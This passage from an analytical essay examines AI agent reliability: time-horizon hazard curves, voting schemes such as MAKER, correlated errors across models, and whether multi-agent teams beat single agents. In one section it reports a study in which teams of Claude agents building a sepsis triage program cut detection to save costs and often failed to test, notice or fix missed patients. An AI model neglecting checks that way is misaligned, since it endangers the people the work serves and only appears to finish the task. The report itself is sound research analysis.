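| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | a little over 1 hour | about 0.1 |

Ord had only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures and judged the difference from 0.32 to be within the noise. The difference is larger for the GPT-5 figures, which LessWrong user tdko posted when METR released them, and larger still for Claude Opus 4.6. All three agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict from their 50% horizons.

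People departed from the model in METR's data too. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave them with a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours, so the gap is larger than it suggests.)

### A hazard that falls with task length

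In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival that allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape parameter $k$ sets how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$ and falls in proportion to $t^{k-1}$ when $k$ is below 1. At $k = 0.6$, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of the hazard at one hour.

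Hamilton's estimates of $k$ ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard was probably not constant, because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade Ord, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had longer horizons because of changes in $\lambda$, while $k$ hardly changed.

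The table shows what different values of $k$ imply for agents with the same 50% horizon.

| | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | $k=0.6$ | $k=0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1.4% | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| Success on a task twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a task ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

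A lower $k$ is therefore neither better nor worse overall. It means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones.

METR uses a different curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^\beta},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. Hamilton found that it fitted about as well as the Weibull, or slightly better. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reached a similar result by predicting success on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve did about equally well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

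The curves disagree only where data is limited. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

METR's horizon data show whether an agent finished each task, not when it went wrong. The fitted hazard comes from comparing success on short tasks with success on longer ones, so it can fall even if no agent ever becomes more reliable during a task.

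Ord had described one way this could happen in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 5% chance of failure each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. The table shows the combined results for both kinds over time.

| Hour | Attempts still on track at the start | Share of those on easy tasks | Chance of failure in this hour |
|---|---|---|---|
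| 1 | 100% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 66% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 57.6% | 78% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 43.9% | 93% | 8.2% |
| 9 | 33.4% | 99% | 5.3% |

The average hazard falls by four-fifths because attempts at hard tasks fail early, so most of the attempts that remain are at easy tasks. A Weibull curve with $k = 0.57$ matches the success rates in this example at one hour and ten hours, and is within six percentage points of them at every hour in between. An analyst who saw only the average hazard could easily conclude that the agent improved with time.

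With more than two kinds of task, the match can be exact. Let $r$ be a task's constant hazard, and suppose hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$. The average success rate at length $t$ is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt} \, h e^{-hr} \, dr = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h},$$

which is METR's logistic curve with $\beta = 1$. Every Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 is also an exact average of constant-hazard curves, for some spread of hazards. No amount of data on success by task length could therefore distinguish an agent that becomes safer from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. This is the same kind of averaging that produced a power law when Schaeffer and colleagues pooled repeated attempts at problems of different difficulty.

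METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results over repeated runs of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance at each task, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

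Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models and 228 tasks. In 83% of pairings of a model with a task, all of the model's runs had the same result. The figure would be about 60% if task length alone set the chance of success and runs were independent. Tasks that take people equally long therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for AI.

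This makes the mixture a likely cause of at least part of the falling hazard, but the hazard within each task may not be constant and could even rise. If the chance of failure in the second hour rose to 6% on easy tasks and 55% on hard ones, the average would still fall from 27.5% to about 23%.

The same caution applies to the gap between people and AI. The human curve averages over people of different ability as well as over tasks, which would lower $k$ even if nobody became more reliable while working. People may also be better at correcting their mistakes, but we can't conclude that from a $k$ of 0.37 alone.

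### Does a fresh agent start again at the beginning?

If the hazard really fell because an agent had been working for a long time, handing the work to a fresh agent would make failure more likely. An agent with $k = 0.6$ and a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task would have an 82% chance of getting through the first hour. Eight fresh agents working an hour each would finish the task only 20% of the time, because each would start at the high initial hazard.

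In the example with easy and hard tasks, one agent gets through eight hours 33% of the time. Eight agents working an hour each would do the same if they passed on their work without loss, because changing agents does not change how hard the task is. After four hours, 93% of the attempts still on track are at easy tasks, and the next hour carries the same 8.2% average risk whether the old agent or a fresh copy does the work. Resetting the average risk to its starting level every hour would wrongly predict a success rate of $0.725^8$, or about 8%.

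A hand-over could still raise the hazard if it lost a good match between model and task. A task may suit one model better than another, and four hours of good work are evidence of such a match. Switching to a different model would lose that advantage, but switching to a fresh copy of the same model would keep it. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis is consistent with such matches, because a model's repeated runs agreed more often than its general ability and the task's general difficulty could explain.

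Some attempts may also go well because the agent found a good plan early. A fresh copy would lose that plan unless the notes included it. The GPT-5 results suggest that this kind of luck matters on a minority of tasks, since every run started fresh and two-thirds of the tasks still had the same outcome each time.

Whether a hand-over helps or harms can depend on what the agent remembers. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, clearing the history helped the non-reasoning models because it removed their earlier errors. But METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In Davidson and colleagues' maze study, agents easily lost information when they had to exchange it. These losses are a good reason to be careful with hand-overs. The fitted hazard curve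 does not show what happens when one agent replaces another midway through a task, so it is not a good reason for such caution.

### METR's latest horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. METR's headline measure is the 50% horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

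Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has an 80% horizon about one-tenth as long as its 50% horizon. If the newest models have the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about four hours. A Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ would give about six hours, and a constant hazard would give about 13.

Under a constant hazard, a 40-hour horizon means about one failure in every 3,500 human-minutes of work. Any single minute is very likely to go well, but a project of four working weeks would succeed only 6% of the time, or 20% with $k = 0.6$. Chains of shorter tasks have the same problem. If a chain needs all ten of its tasks to succeed, and each independently has an 80% chance, the chain succeeds 11% of the time unless something catches the failures.

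The required success rate matters even more. A user who needed 99% reliability could give the agent tasks of about 35 minutes under a constant hazard, but only about two minutes with $k = 0.6$. At the current pace of doubling, the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours in a little under two years in the first case and about three years in the second. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

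Even the 50% figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's task suite at that time had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added longer tasks.

The choice of curve affects the 80% horizon most. Models sometimes fail at tasks that should be trivial, and these failures flatten the logistic curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Part of the gap between the two horizons may therefore come from the shape of the curve.

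The horizons also depend on the accuracy of the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if those times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so estimates of how fast the horizons grow are more certain than estimates of how long they are.

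Equal growth in the horizon doesn't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This plateau is inconsistent with a constant hazard per human-minute, and there may be other plateaus among longer tasks.

Horizons on everyday work appear to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates of 80% horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders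 judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. A long chain of real work is therefore likely to fail sooner than the benchmark horizons suggest.

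## Do agents fail independently, and are their failures caught?

Under the chain model, one failed step ends the task. A system can avoid this if several agents attempt each step and a checker picks out a correct attempt. Suppose a task has ten steps and each agent gets each step right 90% of the time. One agent finishes the task 35% of the time. Three agents with a perfect checker finish it 99% of the time if their errors are independent, because all three fail a given step only once in a thousand tries. If the three always fail on the same steps, they still finish only 35% of the time.

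If errors are independent and the system can catch them, the chain model badly underestimates how well a team performs. If agents' errors are correlated, meaning that they fail on the same items more often than they would by chance, extra agents add less than the coverage formula predicts, and voting helps less than it would with independent errors.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a resting place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The puzzle is a good test of error correction because one wrong move counts as failure, though a short program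 can also solve it.

MAKER gives each move to fresh agents, which are separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns one move and the new position. No agent receives a long history, so earlier mistakes can't accumulate in its context.

Several agents attempt each move. The system accepts an answer once it has $k$ more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-$k$ voting. It throws away answers that are very long or in the wrong format and samples again.

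To see what voting achieves, suppose that votes are independent, that each is right with probability $p$, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. (This is the worst case, since wrong votes split among several answers are easier to beat.) A run of votes that elects the right answer has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. If it has $w$ wrong votes, its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping right and wrong throughout produces a run that elects the wrong answer, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. In every such pair, the first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, so those are the odds that the right answer wins. Its chance of winning is therefore

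$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $k = 1$, the first vote decides each step, and the formula becomes $p^s$, the plain chain model. The table shows the formula's results for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Chance that one vote is right | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
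| 0.9 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 97.6% |
| 0.99 | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.999 | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At $p = 0.999$, an agent without voting would finish the task less than once in $10^{455}$ attempts, but with a margin of three votes it would succeed 99.9% of the time. Each extra vote in the margin divides the error rate per step by about 1,000, so a task 1,000 times as long needs only one more vote in the margin. Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of three, and their system made no errors.

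The result depends on conditions that many tasks don't meet. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, so MAKER only had to carry out a plan. The answers also had to be short and exact enough for the system to match votes. Most importantly, no wrong answer could be more likely than the right one.

### Where the errors clustered

Even in this uniform puzzle, errors clustered on particular steps. If errors were independent, an error rate of one in 1,000 would make the first two votes both wrong on about one step in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues counted far more such steps when they kept overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed many of the double errors but barely changed the average error rate. About 10% of overlong answers were wrong, but such answers were rare.

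Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, more than any other. The right move took disk 2 from the top of the third peg. In the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of that peg, for the top one and placed disk 13 on it. Two of these answers contained the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so their votes were counted separately. If the positions had matched, the right answer would have competed against their combined votes.

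Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same basic design on a puzzle with harder steps. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The models were almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. These are the success rates for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025:

| Pieces per block | Moves | One attempt per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
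|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one, so length can't explain the failures. As with votes on whole answers, more voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If 40% of votes are right and 60% go to one wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and only 2% when it must lead by ten.

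With the lookahead in the last column, the model proposes eight moves instead of one. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. But the system looks ahead only when the first votes disagree, so it would still accept a mistake that every copy made. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so mixing models might help where resampling one model does not.

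### What a small shared error does

If every copy of a model makes the same mistake on a fraction $c$ of steps, no number of votes can correct those steps. The chance of finishing a task of $s$ steps is therefore at most $(1-c)^s$.

If each copy errs on 0.1% of steps and 1% of those errors are common to every copy, then $c$ is one step in 100,000. The 20-disk puzzle would contain about ten such steps on average, and the chance of it having none is about 0.003%. Because every voter would err on these steps, a system with a million voters per step would fail as often as one with a few dozen.

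With voting, the chain model still applies, but with a lower error rate. If a share $r$ of all errors is common to every copy, voting can lengthen the horizon by a factor of at most about $1/r$. At $p = 0.999$, the 50% horizon is 693 steps without voting. Unlimited voting would raise it to about 69,000 steps if 1% of errors are common to every copy, but would only double it if half are.

MAKER's success therefore shows that its model had very few shared errors on this puzzle. A run of 1,048,575 steps without a shared error implies, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur on fewer than about three steps per million. If the model gets one step in 1,000 wrong, that is less than about 0.3% of its errors. The designers could not have known this from their pilot test. They ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times, but each run would have contained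 only about ten errors. That is enough to rule out heavy sharing, but far too few to rule out a share of 1%.

Proving independence in advance gets harder as the required reliability rises. For a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle, the shared error rate has to be below about one in 100 million, and confirming that would take some 300 million test steps without a shared error. Butler and Finelli also raised this problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

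Dependence is usually a matter of degree. In the voting model of *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), a shared failure changes every agent's error rate at once, but the agents still err independently at the new rate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instead treats each model's tendency to err on a question as the sum of a common part and a private part, both normally distributed. If each model is right with probability $\alpha$, above one half, and the common part accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

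$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the number of models grows, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For models that are each right 80% of the time, this floor is 3% when $\rho = 0.2$ and 12% when $\rho = 0.5$. Perfect independence would bring it to zero.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

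In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more.

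Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the computer's precision was limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed neither fault to the specification. A shared education did not explain the overlap either, since the shared faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities. They warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and said that N-version programming could still be useful if engineers allowed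 for shared failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

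Voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 tests, while a majority vote among three failed an average of 131. One very bad program failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all the failures, and voting removed almost all of these, since no trio failed more than 419. But voting did little about the shared fault. If 18 programs failed the same 419 tests, and every trio with at least two of them failed those tests too, that alone would produce the observed average of 131.

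Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much wider set of 224 programming problems and twelve models. After they removed programs that failed a few basic tests, a single program's reliability averaged 88% across problems. Voting among five programs raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

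Raising the chance of success on each such problem from 88% to 91% would allow a chain of them to be only about a third longer with the same overall chance of finishing. In MAKER, copies of a single model were enough because most errors were random slips, but in ordinary programming many errors come from a misunderstanding that the next copy is likely to repeat.

### How often different models make the same mistake

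The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

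Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted correlation into a number of independent votes. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%.

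Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right almost always. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes how unanimous approval can be a sign of a shared mistake if agents' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

Shared errors harm voting and coverage to different degrees, because coverage fails only when every member is wrong, while a vote can fail once enough members choose the same wrong answer. The table includes two tests besides Kohli's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images.

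| Accuracy (%) | Best single model | Vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5 | 84.3 | 98.4 |
| Images, 17 models | 86.3 | 86.7 | 95.1 |
| Sentence pairs, 9 models | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.9 |

In each case, nearly every question was answered correctly by at least one model, but voting barely improved on the best model or did worse. On the legal questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On the images, five of the 17 models belonged to one family, and their shared errors helped outvote the best model on questions it had answered correctly.

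Some of this correlation may come from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, and in some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth only 1.65 independent ones, and it lists errors in the answer key as a possible cause. Difficulty also plays a part, since any two models will tend to fail on the hardest questions. In Kohli's data, however, item difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

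The evidence conflicts on whether better models fail in more similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that they do, but in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weak ones. The studies used different measures. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both missed. As models improve, those questions are increasingly the hardest or the mislabelled ones, which could by itself raise the agreement rate. Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs failed the same tests more often than their individual failure rates predicted. Both studies found far more overlap than independent failures would produce.

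### Teams that check less

A system that cannot rely on votes can still test its work and redo what fails. Checks that catch 90% of failures cut the error rate to about a tenth, which allows tasks about ten times as long.

A checker that shares an agent's blind spots will catch fewer of its errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when those answers matched their own. They often inflated scores more for models from the same company.

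Teams may also check less. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep average costs below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

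The teams' programs caught fewer cases of sepsis. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. Part of the gap reflects a choice to save money by treating fewer patients, so it doesn't measure a loss of ability. But teams were also less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

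The study then compared several ways of organising the work. The first column of figures shows how many points each arrangement gained over the basic team, across all five models. The second shows how much of that gain remained after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught (points) | Gain left after accounting for checking |
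|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Checking accounts for 84% of the single agent's advantage. More than half of the advantage disappeared only when the analysis also included attempts to fix the problem, so testing alone would not have been enough. Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, restored both testing and repair. The document in which the project manager set out safety requirements before dividing the work didn't increase testing and seems to have made the coders more cautious instead. Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the prompt told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

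The analysis can't prove that less checking caused the gap. A language model labelled the behaviour from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The study also tested only teams of Claude models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, and combining the lead and the document was again the most reliable remedy. In this task, however, differences in checking consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

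## Which tasks gain from several agents?

The four models make different predictions about adding agents to a system. The strongest-member model predicts no gain from more copies of the best agent. The coverage model predicts a gain where members differ, and the weakest-link model predicts a gain only where the weakest necessary part improves. The chain model predicts a loss with each extra hand-over, because each one is another step that can fail. If a task changes hands five times and each hand-over has a 95% chance of preserving everything the next agent needs, the hand-overs alone cut the chance of success by 23%.

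### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* is the largest controlled test of these predictions. Kim and colleagues (a different team from the one that measured correlated errors across 350 models) released it in December 2025 with 180 configurations and later expanded it to 260. Each configuration is one model in one structure on one benchmark. The study covers five structures, six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same prompts and tools throughout.

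In the simplest structure, one agent does all the work. In an independent team, three agents work without communicating, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to three sub-agents and combines the results. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to each other.

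The table shows average success rates for single agents and the relative change for the best and worst team structure on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
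| Workbench | Office tasks such as email | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%. Finance Agent accounted for nearly all the gains, and without it the average would be about −15%. Results ranged from a loss of 40 percentage points to a gain of 28.

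### Why finance gained and planning lost

Execution traces, which are step-by-step records of the agents' actions, suggest some reasons. In one PlanCraft task, which is to craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigns the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent does necessary work, because the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory. Meanwhile, messages between the agents use up the budget.

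This loss fits the chain model, in which needless hand-overs add overhead and risk. But hand-overs can't explain the −70% result, because agents in an independent team never exchange work. Each of those agents may have had too small a budget, and combining three separate outputs doesn't help when a task needs one correct sequence of moves.

On Finance Agent, a single agent searched the news, skimmed company filings and then followed one lead after another. In a centralised team, one agent covered regulation and news, another read the filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. None of them needed the others' results, and the orchestrator combined their work at the end. If thin research limited the single agent, the team's gain fits the weakest-link model, although Kim and colleagues did not score the parts separately. Coverage is a less likely explanation because the agents in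 these teams had the same tools and mostly ran on the same model.

Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. Finance Agent scored 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42, so difficulty alone doesn't distinguish them. The score also partly reflects how much performance teams of agents lost on a benchmark, so it isn't independent evidence of why they lost it.

The paper describes computation as matched between single agents and teams, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other details fit this poorly. A single agent was limited to 10 iterations of its loop, while the sub-agents of a centralised team could run up to 45 in total. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. If teams had more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, but part of their gain on Finance Agent could have come from extra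 searching, which a single agent with a higher limit could also have done.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations and found that extra agents helped less when a single agent already performed well. The estimated gain reaches zero when a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their explanation is that coordination always adds overhead, while a better single agent leaves less room for improvement.

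The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores reproduce this figure if each case uses the best score of the four team structures. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, so the best of four will often beat a low single-agent score by luck. If each case uses the average score of the four structures instead, the rule is right in 13 of 16.

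The regression supports the 45% threshold less firmly than the headline result suggests. The threshold is the ratio of two coefficients. The coefficient for team size was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other, which measures how the effect of team size changes with single-agent success, was significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The finding that remained significant after this correction was that success rates are higher on tasks where single agents do well, which doesn't imply that the gains from teamwork disappear on those tasks.

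The threshold has exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams slightly outperformed single agents on Workbench, even though single agents succeeded 63% of the time. Centralised teams did worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, even though single agents succeeded only 34% of the time. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

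Three newer models followed the general pattern on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone, and its best team improved on that by 7%. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 36% and 34% of the time alone, and their best teams improved on that by about 40%.

A simple model of discussion shows how such a threshold could arise. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, supposes that each round of discussion corrects a share $a$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of right ones. If a share $p$ of the answers is right beforehand, the round changes it by

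$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is negative when $p > a/(a+b)$. If discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 25% of right ones, it starts to do harm at 44%. If it spoils only 5% of right answers, the threshold rises to 80%. A reliable outside checker would move the threshold close to 100% by rejecting changes for the worse. A threshold near 45% may therefore describe how these particular teams worked, and a better-organised team could have a much higher one.

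### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in execution traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Teams didn't fail 17 times as often, since single agents failed 53% of the time and no team could have failed even twice as often on average.

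The task-level figure is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time overall, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, a ratio of about 1.01.

The trace-level figures are also of little help in explaining which systems succeed. In a regression that controlled for other factors, error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66), and its effect did not vary significantly with the number of tools (p = 0.33). It seemed to do more harm where single agents already performed well (p = 0.03 after correcting for the similarity of results within a benchmark). These effects are hard to separate because Kim and colleagues used the same value of each coordination measure for a given team structure on every benchmark.

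The full regression explained about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A simpler version with only model capability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added very little. The regression correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from benchmarks used to fit it. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for each of the three newer models, and each time another structure did better.

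### Small samples and similar members

With 20 tasks, one extra success raises a score by five percentage points. GPT-5's single-agent score of 65% on SWE-bench Verified has a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 85%, so comparisons between individual teams on that benchmark are unreliable. The regression also includes only models from 2025 or earlier. If gains from teamwork do shrink as single agents improve, newer models would gain less on these six benchmarks, though they might still gain on harder tasks.

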